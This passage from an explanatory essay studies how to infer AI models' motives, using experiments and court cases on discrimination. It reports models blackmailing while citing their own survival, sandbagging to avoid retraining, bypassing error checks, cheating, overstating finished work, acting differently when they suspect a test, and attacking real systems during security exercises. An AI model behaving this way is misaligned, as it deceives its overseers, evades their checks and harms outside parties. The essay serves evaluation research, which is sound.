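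Sentences about self-preservation, such as those declaring that the model's survival came before ethics, disappeared after one to four removals, faster than any other kind. Removing them hardly changed the outcome. The measure of change, which is zero when two sets of outcomes are identical, was about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the threatening email had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the talk of survival was mostly after-the-fact rationalisation.

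That conclusion holds for the sentences but is less certain for the motive. A model can act on something it never writes down, such as a hint about the answer. In another experiment, the researchers took chains of thought that had followed a hint without mentioning it and moved them into a prompt that had no hint. With each added sentence, the model became slightly more likely to give the hinted answer. The hint had shaped what the model recalled and when it doubted itself. A wish to survive could also shape a model's reasoning without being stated. To test for such a wish, an evaluator would have to remove the threat and keep everything else the same, including the affair and any goal the blackmail might serve.

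*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* came closer to this by adding consequences for other parties, such as layoffs in the engineering team or the deactivation of other copies of the agent. The rate of misbehaviour did not change consistently, although the models generally acknowledged the consequences. The paper infers that self-preservation outweighed the harm to others. This is in tension with the result of Macar and colleagues, but the two studies tested different models. Indifference to the engineers also does not prove that a model values its own survival, because a model acting out a story would ignore them too.

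### A job the model would rather not do

*Model Incrimination* investigates Kimi K2 Thinking more systematically. The model bypassed an error check in 13% of runs instead of fixing a library full of errors. The researchers first read its chain of thought to collect possible explanations, then change the environment to test them. Because nobody knows the true motive, they rely on separate experiments that support the same explanation.

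Kimi's complaints about the amount of work suggested that it was avoiding effort. If so, it should bypass the check less often when there is less to fix. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that the bypass rate fell smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. This is more persuasive than a single drop, because a chance side effect of one edit would be unlikely to produce a series of results in the predicted order.

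Uncertainty about the scope of the job could also explain the fall. Fixing a handful of errors looks like part of a small coding job, but when there are a great many, the model might reasonably doubt that the user wanted it to rewrite the library. The researchers tested this by describing the situation to Kimi in the third person and asking what to do. If Kimi misunderstood the job, it should sometimes have answered that the errors could stay, but it never did. This suggests that Kimi can work out what the user wants, although it is weaker evidence of what Kimi had in mind halfway through the task. A further test could keep every error and supply a tool that fixes them all at once. That would reduce the effort without changing the scope of the job, so a model that was only avoiding work should stop bypassing the check.

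The researchers next tested whether Kimi knew that the user would object. They let it choose whether a reviewer would see a small part of its work, which would not reveal the bypass, or a larger part, which would. A model with something to hide should choose the smaller part more often after a bypass than after honest work, but Kimi did not. This might mean that it saw nothing wrong with the bypass. The researchers are cautious about this interpretation because Kimi may instead have suspected a test, misunderstood how the choice worked, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide it.

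### The dispute over o3

The fourth case led to an unusually open argument between researchers. According to the documentation in the mathematics test that DeepSeek R1 misread, a model that scores above 50% on arithmetic will not be deployed and will lose its knowledge of the subject through further training. After reading this, some models score low on purpose.

Aditya and Gerson designed two changes to remove R1's misunderstanding. In one, they deleted an opening line about seeing whether the model could be deployed, marked the passage about consequences as a note for developers, and lengthened the rest of the documentation. In the other, they moved the passage into a log of past edits, where they wrote that the policy still applied but that the model was not supposed to see it. Both versions kept the threat, but R1's sandbagging largely vanished. Sandbagging also vanished when they tried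 the same changes on OpenAI's o3, and they concluded in their post that confusion fully explained the behaviour of both models.

Bronson Schoen, who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment* (2025), objected. That study tested o3 under a much larger set of changes in a similar environment and concluded that o3 was at least partly trying to avoid the consequences of a high score. Schoen's main evidence was that o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when the documentation attached other consequences to a high score. If o3 simply read the documentation as an instruction to fail, Schoen argued, it should have made the same mistake when the consequences were different.

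Aditya and Gerson replied that this evidence fitted both explanations. The prompt began by saying that the testers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. Only a threat to deployment contradicted that line, so only that threat would confuse the model about what the testers wanted. They made a similar point about Schoen's finding that it took very explicit instructions to stop o3 from underperforming. A confused model would improve gradually as its instructions became clearer, and so would a model whose obedience slowly outweighed its wish to be deployed. Schoen had also pointed out that when o3 graded its own transcripts, it concluded that nobody would believe it was confused. Aditya and Gerson did not think this showed what o3 had been thinking during the test, because o3 might well say the same about another model's transcript if told the transcript was its own.

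Aditya and Gerson then described the experiment that would change their minds, which was to remove deployment from the opening prompt and vary the consequences again. Schoen had such data from the original study, with 200 runs for each version. Across the prompts, the control consequences produced no statistically significant sandbagging, and the accuracy gap was exactly zero in all but one case. Many prompts without the line about deployment still produced significant sandbagging when the consequence was a loss of deployment or knowledge. Aditya and Gerson agreed that this dealt with their objection.

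Both sides made concessions. Aditya and Gerson withdrew their statement that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour. They said that o3 had been an afterthought in a study of R1, that OpenAI does not reveal its full chain of thought, and that they should either have discussed the earlier study or left o3 out. They stood by their conclusion about R1 but agreed that somebody should run the consequence test on it. Schoen accepted that o3's behaviour in their environment was consistent with confusion, and said he did not know R1 well enough to have firm expectations about it. He claimed only that some of o3's sandbagging came from a wish for deployment, not that most of it did or that o3 wanted to preserve itself.

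Schoen thought the two edits were hardly evidence. He expected that if you took a model deliberately trained to sandbag and searched for changes to its environment, you could find some that made the sandbagging stop. He added that models are prone to motivated reasoning about what the user wants, so "the model was confused" will always be available as an excuse. Aditya and Gerson replied that they had not searched. They had allowed only changes that clarified the user's wishes, had ruled out telling the model not to underperform, and had developed the edits on R1 before applying them once to o3.

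Schoen's argument about o3 is stronger, because confusion about the opening line cannot explain behaviour that persists without that line. But his data do not show whose interests o3 was trying to protect by avoiding the consequences. A model might underperform because it wants to keep its knowledge, or because it believes its developers would be worse off if it lost that knowledge. Either way, the model is deliberately scoring low, and a developer would want to stop it. But the two motives predict different behaviour once the developers say plainly that they would rather have the true score.

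The dispute also shows how an honest investigation can go wrong. Two independent edits removed the behaviour, both had a sensible rationale, and the researchers had not tuned them to the model. Schoen worries that an investigator who stopped there would have cleared o3 and missed a real motive. The edits showed that the behaviour depended on how the documentation presented the threat, but because neither edit varied the threat itself, they could not rule out that it played a part.

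### What makes a change a fair test

An edit should change only the disputed cause, which is harder when rewording a prompt than when changing the name on a résumé. Aditya and Gerson had this difficulty in the secret-number experiment, where Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8% of runs. To see whether the pressure of an evaluation mattered, they presented the task as a casual guessing game, and cheating fell to 56.5%. The transcripts showed that the casual version also introduced a new influence, because the model saw no serious purpose and began to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick. This probably increased cheating while the lower stakes reduced it, so the measured fall may understate the effect of the stakes.

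An edit can also fail to change the cause it targets. The obvious way to clear up R1's confusion was to add a sentence saying that the testers wanted to measure its maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, compared with 6.3% with the more thorough changes. In its reasoning, R1 often quoted the new sentence and then argued that the documentation mattered more. Someone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that R1 understood the testers and defied them. Experimenters use a *manipulation check* to test whether an edit had its intended effect. For a model, this usually means reading the chain of thought, or asking the model in a separate run what it thinks the user wants.

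Edits to the chain of thought need the same care. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as doubts or ethical objections. Sentences they wrote themselves or copied from elsewhere had almost no effect. When they resampled until the model produced a sentence with the same meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped completely. The handwritten sentences often did not fit the model's train of thought, and the model ignored or overrode them. Insertion can work, since planted sentences had large effects in the experiment about lists of great scientists. But when an inserted sentence changes nothing, the reason may be that it fit poorly with the surrounding reasoning.

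Schoen and Palisade complain that some edit can always make the behaviour disappear, which is partly because trying many edits makes a chance success likely. Suppose an edit unrelated to the motive has a 5% chance of removing the behaviour anyway, by distracting the model or changing the tone. An investigator who tries 20 such edits has a 64% chance of finding at least one that removes it. The remedy is to choose the edits before seeing their results and to report every one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda partly did this by tuning their instructions on Gemini and then applying them to two OpenAI models. Aditya and Gerson similarly applied their R1 edits to o3.

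Choosing scenes because the model behaved badly in them can also mislead investigators, since some of those scenes looked bad partly by luck. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs of every scene, a few scenes will still show 25% in a small sample. An investigator who edits one of these scenes and reruns it may get 10% and credit the edit for the drop. Statisticians call this circular analysis, and fresh runs of the original scene are enough to expose it. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), takes explicit measures against it when studying rare behaviour.

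UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes a study in which the researchers set out their changes in advance. They chose 12 features of a situation that might matter and built 11 environments in which they could switch each feature on or off independently. They ran 23 models more than 600,000 times with random combinations of these features. Six of the features were "strategic", meaning that they would matter to a model pursuing its own ends, such as a threat to its continued operation or human monitoring of its actions. The other six, such as the date of the scenario or a reminder not to do anything humans would disapprove of, did not change what the model stood to gain.

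The strategic features accounted for about half of the changes in behaviour (30% to 70% in most models), and the other features accounted for the rest. Telling a model that the humans' aims differed from its own raised the rate of unsanctioned acts by a factor of roughly 1.5, depending on the model's ability. Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour lowered the rate by a comparable amount. UK AISI takes this as partial support for the view that some of the alarming one-off cases reflected real misalignment. It also points out that the split depends on which twelve features it chose, and that a goal conflict might raise the rate only by drawing the model's attention to the opportunity for such acts.

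Testing random combinations of features can also reveal influences that changing one feature at a time might miss, because one influence can hide another. In the funding-email study, the country where the company operated seemed to matter little until the researchers removed several stronger influences.

Changing one feature of the situation helps only if the competing explanations predict different results. In the o3 dispute, stronger instructions were bound to reduce sandbagging whether the model was confused or wanted deployment. Varying the consequences while keeping the instructions fixed was a better test, because a model that only misreads instructions should behave the same whatever the consequences. A test that varies the chance of getting caught uses the same logic. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* found that models misbehaved less when they learned that an audit was likely, whereas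 a model that sees nothing wrong with its act should not be deterred by an audit. However, the model may learn from the mention of an audit that somebody would object to the act. An evaluator could separate this effect from deterrence by mentioning the audit in every version and changing only its probability.

The most useful changes may be those that an innocent model would respond to and a hostile one would not. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated on puzzles and was very hard to stop by prompting. When the researchers had it play against a human, most of the cheating stopped. They would have been more worried if it had continued, because a model that cheats because it thinks a puzzle is a harmless exercise should stop once a person could lose as a result.

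### When a change makes no difference

Finding no effect is often the most important result in an investigation. If a model behaves just as well when it could gain from misbehaving, that is some evidence of good character. Evaluation awareness weakens this evidence, because a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well in both versions of the situation.

The absence of a cover-up is weaker evidence of innocence if the model may have recognised the test. In an invented example, an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model knew it was going against its user, and gives it a chance to cover up. A model that knew would cover up with probability 0.8, and a model that didn't know would do something that looks like a cover-up with probability 0.1. If the evaluator sees no cover-up, the probability that the model knew falls from 20% to about 5%. But if a model that knew would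 recognise the test three times out of four, and would then act just like one that didn't know, the same result lowers the probability only to about 17%.

Models differ in how strongly they react to a suspected test. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* included a version that openly described the scenario as a behavioural evaluation. Claude Opus 4 misbehaved almost as often as before, DeepSeek R1 misbehaved somewhat less, and Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell to the level it showed when an audit was very likely. Good behaviour in a recognisable test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4. An evaluator can measure this reaction in any model by running the test with and without such an announcement, although telling a model that it is in a test is not quite the same as letting it work that out for itself.

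The usual way to check whether noticing a test changes a model's behaviour is to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it does not. Aditya and Gerson did this for Kimi K2.5 and found nearly the same behaviour in both groups. They concluded that the model had noticed something artificial without adjusting to it. A reader pointed out that the two groups would also match if the model had recognised the test every time and mentioned it only occasionally. Another suggested that a model might mention tests more often as they become more realistic, since it needs to reason about whether it is being tested only when the answer is not obvious. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it did not notice one.

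Models' ability to detect tests matters more with each generation. *From 8B to Frontier* ran blackmail, espionage and murder scenarios on 22 models from nine developers and found that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have largely removed the harmful behaviour from models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It also notes that the latest Claude and GPT models are very good at telling a test from real use. Either better training or better detection of tests would produce low rates of harmful behaviour in these scenarios, which are now well known.

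This problem is less serious when the change does alter behaviour. If o3 had recognised the mathematics test and decided to look innocent, it should have scored normally whatever the consequence, so its selective failures are hard to explain that way. It could still have failed selectively because it thought it was playing a game. Evaluators can therefore learn more from a test where an innocent model should behave differently in the two versions, as with the human opponent, than from one where it should behave the same in both.

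## Statistics: patterns across many decisions

Experiments like these compare how often a model does something in two versions of a situation. Chance alone can make these rates differ, so an evaluator has to know how large a difference it could produce. American courts faced the same problem in jury selection cases where no official had admitted to discriminating and the main evidence was a long list of names.

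### Expected and observed jurors

In 1972 a grand jury in Hidalgo County, Texas, indicted Rodrigo Partida for burglary with intent to rape. After his conviction he argued that the county kept Mexican-Americans like him off its grand juries. A judge appointed a few jury commissioners, who chose 15 to 20 people largely as they saw fit, and the grand jury came from that list. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 39% of the people it had summoned over 11 years (339 of 870).

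In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court worked out what a random draw would have produced:

- Expected number: 870 × 0.791 ≈ 688
- Standard deviation: √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12
- Gap: (688 − 339) ÷ 12 ≈ 29 standard deviations

The standard deviation measures how far a random draw typically lands from the expected number. About 95% of draws land within two standard deviations of it. The Court noted that a social scientist would doubt a draw was random if the gap exceeded two or three standard deviations. The Court put the probability of a gap of 29 standard deviations at less than 1 in 10^140.

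This calculation rules out only chance. The commissioners might have passed over people who could not read, and Mexican-Americans in the county had less schooling on average. The Court checked this roughly by looking only at adults over 25 with some schooling. Mexican-Americans made up 65% of that group, which still leaves a gap of about 16 standard deviations. A lower court had suggested that the bias was economic, because the commissioners came from the wealthier classes and tended to choose their peers. The counts cannot distinguish that explanation from ethnic prejudice, since both would keep many of the same people off the list.

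Partida won, five votes to four, because his case rested on more than statistics. The commissioners had wide discretion and could recognise Spanish surnames, and Texas never called them to explain how they chose. Three of the five commissioners in his case were Mexican-American, but the majority refused to presume that people never discriminate against their own group.

### What to compare with

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) shows how much a statistical inference depends on the expected number. Hazelwood, a school district outside St. Louis, hired 405 teachers in the two school years after Title VII began to cover public employers, and 15 of them were Black. The trial judge compared the district's few Black teachers with its few Black pupils and saw nothing suspicious. The Supreme Court called this comparison a fundamental misconception, because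 the district did not hire teachers from among its pupils. The right comparison was with qualified teachers in the area where the district recruited, but the parties disagreed about which area that was.

| Comparison pool | Black share of teachers | Expected hires | Actual hires | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis city and county | 15.4% | 62 | 15 | 6.5 |
| County without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 15 | 1.7 |

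The city's schools were trying to keep a teaching staff that was half Black, and Hazelwood argued that including the city's teachers distorted the comparison. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial judge to choose the pool. Justice Stevens, dissenting, noted that about a third of Hazelwood's new teachers had been living in the city, so the city was obviously part of the market. He added that even the smaller gap counted slightly against the district, because one of his law clerks had calculated that random hiring would produce a shortfall that large only about 5% of the time.

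An evaluator has to make the same choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding agent deletes its monitoring file in 60 of 400 clean-up jobs. If it deletes 4% of all files, we would expect 16 deletions, and 60 is 11 standard deviations above that. But most files are in daily use, and an agent tidying up has no reason to delete them. If it deletes 13% of the files that nothing has opened for a month, and the monitoring file is one of those, we would expect 52 deletions, and 60 is 1.2 standard deviations above that.

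The pool of unused files is better because it contains only files that the agent had an ordinary reason to delete. A pool can also be too narrow. If the evaluator compared the monitor only with other oversight tools, an agent trying to escape oversight might delete all of them at the same rate, and the monitor would not stand out. The trial judge in *Hazelwood* made a similar mistake when he compared one small number with another.

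### From a pattern to a single decision

The government sued Hazelwood over a "pattern or practice" of discrimination. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that in such a case the government must show that discrimination was the employer's "standard operating procedure", not just a few isolated acts. The leading example is *Teamsters v. United States* (1977, reproduced by FindLaw), in which the defendants were a national trucking company and the drivers' union. Of the company's 1,828 long-distance drivers, who held its best driving jobs, eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames, although these groups made up 5% and 4% of all its employees. The company had hired all eight Black drivers after the litigation began.

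The government also presented testimony about more than 40 specific incidents, which the Court said "brought the cold numbers convincingly to life". An employer can answer such a case by showing that it made too few decisions to reveal a regular practice, but this company kept hiring drivers for years, and almost all of them were white.

Once a pattern is proved, the court can order the employer to change its hiring practices without examining any individual rejection. When rejected applicants ask for compensation, the court presumes that each rejection followed the policy, so the employer has to prove that it had a lawful reason. A developer could treat a model similarly. A well-established pattern of harm justifies restricting the model and gives the developer a reason to suspect the usual cause when the next incident occurs.

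Ten years later, in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to draw a conclusion about a single decision from a pattern across many. Georgia had sentenced McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer during a robbery. A study led by David Baldus covered over 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. Defendants charged with killing white people received the death penalty in 11% of cases, and those charged with killing Black people in 1%. After allowing for 39 nonracial factors, the study found that defendants were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death if the victim was white.

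Baldus testified that race mattered most in cases of middling severity, where the decision could go either way, and he put McCleskey's case in this group. In these cases, 34.4% of defendants with white victims were sentenced to death, compared with 14.4% of those with Black victims. If the victim's race accounted for the whole difference, about 58% of the death sentences in the white-victim cases (20 ÷ 34.4) would not have occurred had the victims been Black. Any one defendant who received such a sentence would then more likely than not have avoided it had the victim been Black.

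The Court assumed that the study was statistically valid but ruled against McCleskey, five to four. It reasoned that an unexplained gap in an employer's decisions over the years suggests a consistent policy, because those decisions are all attributable to the employer. The Georgia figures, however, combined the verdicts of hundreds of different juries. Juries also weigh innumerable factors that differ from case to case, while an employer judges everyone against the requirements of one job. And an employer can explain its figures, but jurors may not testify about their motives. The majority also wanted "exceptionally clear proof" before inferring that anyone had abused their discretion, because discretion is central to criminal justice.

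A thousand runs of one model all come from the same trained network, so they are more like one employer's decisions than the verdicts of hundreds of juries. The main objection in *McCleskey* is therefore much weaker for these runs. It still applies fully to statistics that combine many models, or many versions of one model. For example, the fact that half of all models cheat on a test is little evidence of whether a particular model cheated on purpose.

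A pattern across one model's runs gives only a probability that a motive was at work in a given incident. Suppose a model does harm in 30% of runs with an incentive and 12% without it. Then at least 18 of every 30 harmful runs with the incentive would have been harmless without it, so the chance that the incentive made the difference in any one of them is at least 60%. The same estimate applies to a real incident only if it resembles the tests. The evaluator would still have to find out how the incentive made the difference. It could have given the model a reason to do harm, or the text describing it could have confused the model.

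### Finding one employer among many

Statistics about many decision-makers can still help us judge one of them. *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2021) shows how, using experiments in which researchers sent fictitious résumés to real job openings. In one experiment, they sent four résumés to each of 2,305 online job advertisements. Applicants with distinctively white names got a callback 18.0% of the time, and those with distinctively Black names 15.4%.

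An average gap of 2.6 percentage points between callback rates for white and Black applicants could mean that every employer discriminates a little or that a few discriminate heavily. Kline and Walters found that most barely discriminate and a few do so heavily, and they estimate that 17% discriminate by race. An employer that called back both of two white applicants and neither of two Black ones might have done so by chance, but they calculate that at least 85% of such employers discriminate.

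The inference combines an employer's four responses with what the whole experiment shows about employers overall. In their working paper, Kline and Walters point out that if no employer discriminated, even the most suspicious-looking responses would be luck. The population figures are therefore a prior probability, and the individual employer's responses update it.

Four applications per job are too few to identify discriminating employers reliably. With ten, Kline and Walters estimate that a regulator could detect 7% to 10% of discriminating jobs while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of the others. Out of 1,000 jobs, the regulator would catch 12 to 17 of the 170 discriminating jobs and wrongly flag at most one or two of the other 830. Nearly every flagged job would deserve an investigation. But about 16% of the unflagged jobs would also be discriminating, only slightly below the 17% among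 all jobs.

A developer who monitors its agents faces the same trade-off. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that monitoring must produce few false alarms, because each alarm takes so much work to investigate that too many would make forensics infeasible. But a monitor that rarely raises false alarms may also miss most of what it is meant to detect, so the fact that an agent has never triggered it is very weak evidence that the agent is aligned.

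Evaluators can test a model far more than ten times. Kline and Walters expect their method to work less well if researchers send many more applications to each employer, because it treats every callback as an independent random event. An employer might stop calling after finding enough good candidates, or notice the experiment. Kline and Walters checked for such effects, for example by testing whether early applications got more callbacks than later ones, and found none with up to eight applications per job. A model that starts afresh each time has no information about earlier runs, but its runs can still be related because many of them start from the same prompt.

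### When a hundred runs are worth eighteen

In a hypothetical experiment, a model does harm in 30 of 100 runs with an incentive and in 12 of 100 without one. The overall rate is 21%, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.21 × 0.79 × 2 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.058. The difference of 0.18 is about 3.1 standard errors. If the runs are independent, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a difference this large.

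Now suppose that each set of 100 consists of ten prompts run ten times each. Some prompts may lead to harm in most runs and others in almost none. Statisticians describe this with a correlation that is 0 if two runs of the same prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if every run of a prompt ends in the same way. With n runs per prompt and correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

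1 + (n − 1)ρ

With ten runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same prompt, the variance is 5.5 times what it would be if the runs were independent. The standard error is therefore about 2.3 times as large, and the difference falls from 3.1 standard errors to about 1.3. Chance could easily produce a difference that size, for instance if the evaluator happened to write a few more provocative prompts for the version with the incentive.

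Each set of 100 runs is then equivalent to about 18 independent ones. Adding 900 runs, so that each of the same ten prompts is run 100 times, would raise this only to about 20. Running 100 different prompts once each would be much better.

Another solution is to write ten prompts, each in one version with the incentive and one without, and compare the two versions. Differences between prompts then largely cancel out. If the incentive had no effect, the chance of the model doing more harm with it in all ten pairs would be about 1 in 1,000. But prompts that share a template can share a flaw, such as an ambiguous sentence that the incentive makes more misleading.

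An evaluator who reruns the deleted-monitor incident 100 times gets a good estimate of how often the agent deletes the monitor in that situation, but can't reliably use those runs to describe what the agent does in general.

The calculation in *Castaneda* also assumed that each selection was independent, although the commissioners chose names in lists of 16 to 20, and each list may have reflected the habits of the people who drew it up. The disparity was so large that this hardly matters. Even with a correlation of 0.5 within each list, the gap would be about 9 standard deviations. A similar correction would reduce the gap of 1.7 standard deviations in *Hazelwood* to one that chance could easily explain, and many experiments on models have results closer to those in *Hazelwood* than to those in *Castaneda*.

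### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Differences between runs of the same prompt can themselves be informative. Hägele and colleagues measure the split between bias and variance with two formulas:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error incoherence = Variance ÷ Error

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that answers 14 every time has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 16 and its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half averages 10, so it has no bias. Its variance is 16, so its mean squared error is also 16, but its incoherence is 1. Incoherence measures the share of the error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the error is.

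The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, which were leading reasoning models in summer 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Incoherence rose sharply when a model reasoned for longer than it usually did on the same problem. But giving a model a larger reasoning budget made its errors slightly more coherent, so long reasoning may partly be a sign that the model is already unsure.

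Larger models made more coherent errors on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were at least as incoherent as those of smaller models. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that approaches the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As these models grew, both their bias and their variance fell, but bias fell much faster, so variance made up a larger share of their error. The incoherent share of a model's errors can therefore rise while the model does less harm of every kind.

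These results only partly support the paper's prediction that failures will resemble industrial accidents rather than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. The method needs tasks with known right answers, such as the exam questions and coding tests used here. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. A model that answers hard physics questions erratically may still have a consistent goal of avoiding oversight.

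The measure is also awkward for acts that a model either commits or does not. Suppose a harmful act scores 1, a harmless one scores 0, and the target is 0. A model that does harm in a share p of runs then has a bias of p and a variance of p(1 − p), so its error is p and its incoherence is 1 − p. Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed the error check in 13% of runs, which gives an incoherence of 0.87, so by that figure its conduct was mostly random. Yet the rate fell steadily with the amount of work. A weak motive that leads to harm in about one run in eight looks like noise until someone varies the conditions that affect it.

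An error that recurs in nearly every run has a stable cause and will probably happen again, but the cause may be a false belief or a missing skill. Different errors that serve the same end in different situations are better evidence of a goal. Suppose an agent that keeps a company's accounts makes many mistakes. If it always enters prices too high, it probably misreads invoices. If it enters one supplier's prices too low and its competitors' too high, and loses only the complaints about that supplier, these different mistakes all benefit that supplier. A single fault in reading numbers would not explain this pattern, but an association learned in training might, as with the models that favoured some job applicants without mentioning it. The evaluator would therefore still have to ask whether the agent knew what it was doing.

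### Scores below chance

When a model scores far below chance, its wrong answers can show that it had the information to give right ones. Psychologists use this idea to detect people who fake memory loss. They show the person a series of pictures, then pairs of pictures, and ask which one in each pair the person saw before. Someone who remembers nothing will guess and get about half right. A person who scores far below half has usually recognised the right pictures and avoided them.

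A model that answers 100 two-choice questions by guessing, because it lacks the ability to do better, would score near 50. The probability that it would get 35 or fewer right is about 0.2%, and for 40 or fewer it is about 3%, so a score has to be well below half to be strong evidence against guessing. If a model scores 35, an evaluator can be fairly confident that its answers depend on something related to the right answers.

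A score clearly below chance is a possible sign of sandbagging, but many sandbagging models would not produce one. They could answer at random, or get 60 questions right when they could have got 95. The test also needs questions with a fixed set of options. If the model has to write out the answer to a sum, guessing scores almost nothing, so no score can fall clearly below chance.

A model can also score below chance while trying its best. The memory test works because there is no doubt about which pictures the person saw. Suppose instead that a model has to pick the better of two research proposals, and a panel of experts decides the right answers. A model that prefers bold proposals will often disagree with experts who prefer feasible ones, and might match them on only 35 of 100 pairs. Its low score comes from a different view of what makes research good, not from guessing or hiding what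 it knows. Questions built around popular misconceptions can have the same effect, because a model that has absorbed the misconception will be wrong more often than if it guessed. A habit of choosing the first option can also lower the score below chance if the right answer usually comes second.

The evaluator can separate these explanations by changing the consequences of the score. If the model scores low because its taste differs from the experts', its score should stay low when nothing depends on it. If the model was avoiding the consequences of a high score, its score should rise when the evaluator removes them, as o3's did in the mathematics test. The evaluator can also ask the model which proposal the experts would prefer. A model that merely disagrees with them may then do much better, but a model with a reason to fail would still have that reason.

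Scoring below chance is therefore strong evidence against ignorance but weaker evidence about motive. On a two-choice test, DeepSeek R1's misreading of its documentation could have made it score far below 50% without intending to deceive.

### Agents that overstate their success

Coding agents sometimes report that a job is finished when it is not. In a comment on a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, a reader who had seen such problems in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that cannot assess it accurately. The reader noted that an ideal model would say when it lacked an ability, but that today's models largely cannot recognise when they lack one.

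One transcript often can't show whether a harmful output reflects a goal or a mistake. For example, an agent might write some code, check it superficially and report success. It may believe the report, or it may have stopped checking because it did not want to find a problem. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says the difference is very hard to establish from single cases, and perhaps undefined for them. It suggests looking instead at whether the behaviour becomes more frequent with task difficulty, the level of oversight and the model's own interest in the outcome.

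The two explanations make some of the same predictions and some different ones.

| What the evaluator changes | If the agent cannot judge its work | If the agent wants to look successful |
|---|---|---|
| The task is harder | It overstates more often | It overstates more often |
| A reviewer will check the result | Little change | It overstates less often |
| It reports on another agent's work | Little change | It overstates less often |
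| Failure has no consequences for it | Little change | It overstates less often |

Difficulty is a poor test on its own, because both explanations predict the same result. It can also mislead if the evaluator counts false reports across all tasks, since an agent can only overstate its success when it has failed, and hard tasks produce more failures. Suppose an agent misreports 20% of its failures, whatever the task. If it fails 10 of 100 easy tasks and 50 of 100 hard ones, its false reports rise from 2 to 10 even though its honesty hasn't changed. The evaluator should therefore measure false reports as a share of failed tasks.

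Varying oversight is more useful, but an agent that expects a review may also test its code more thoroughly. It may then report a failure it would otherwise have missed, even if it has never written anything it believed to be false. The evaluator can control for this by showing the agent the failed test results in every run, so that it doesn't need to test further to find the failure. An agent that still claims success might have overlooked or misunderstood the results. But if it claims success in 25% of unreviewed runs and 3% of reviewed ones, across many different tasks, a general inability to read test results cannot explain the difference.

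The remaining innocent explanation is that mentioning a reviewer makes the agent read more carefully. The evaluator can test this by announcing a review of something else, such as the layout of the code. If the announcement makes the agent more careful, its reports should improve as much as they did when the review covered whether the code works. If they improve only when the review covers whether the code works, the agent is adjusting its claims to what the reviewer can check.

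## Incident investigations: what the model knew when it caused harm

In the summer of 2026, investigators had to decide whether a mistaken belief could excuse several AI models that had attacked real companies and people during security tests. Some of the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. American employment law has a similar excuse, called the honest-belief rule. Courts usually excuse an employer who fires someone over misconduct that never happened, as long as the employer sincerely believed it did, because that belief is a reason for the firing other than race or sex.

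### The honest-belief rule

In *Kariotis v. Navistar International Transportation Corp.* (1997), a company suspected an employee on leave after knee surgery was exaggerating her disability. It had investigators film her going about her day, then fired her for fraud without consulting her doctors. The Seventh Circuit ruled for the company. The judges accepted that the company might have been careless, but they asked only whether it honestly believed she had committed fraud.

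The Sixth Circuit applies a stricter test. In *Smith v. Chrysler Corp.* (1998), it required the employer to have reasonably relied on the particular facts it had when it made the decision. The investigation need not be perfect, but the decision must be "reasonably informed and considered".

Even where the law does not require an employer's belief to be reasonable, an unreasonable one can count against the employer. The Seventh Circuit noted in *Gordon v. United Airlines* (2001) that the more unreasonable a belief looks, the less likely the employer really held it. If a manager says he fired someone for theft, but the records on his desk showed nothing missing, a jury may doubt that he believed there was a theft.

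People can also deliberately avoid learning the truth, which lawyers call *wilful blindness*. In the patent case *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The U.S. Supreme Court treats wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge only if the person believes there is a high probability that the fact is true and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Someone who is aware only of a risk is reckless, and someone who should have known of the risk but did not is negligent.

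### Anthropic's reversal

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve secret information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's live database.

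At the time, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated this explanation, reporting that Mythos 5 had uploaded its package "believing it was part of a simulation". The main evidence was that Claude had regularly called the internet a simulation in its chain of thought.

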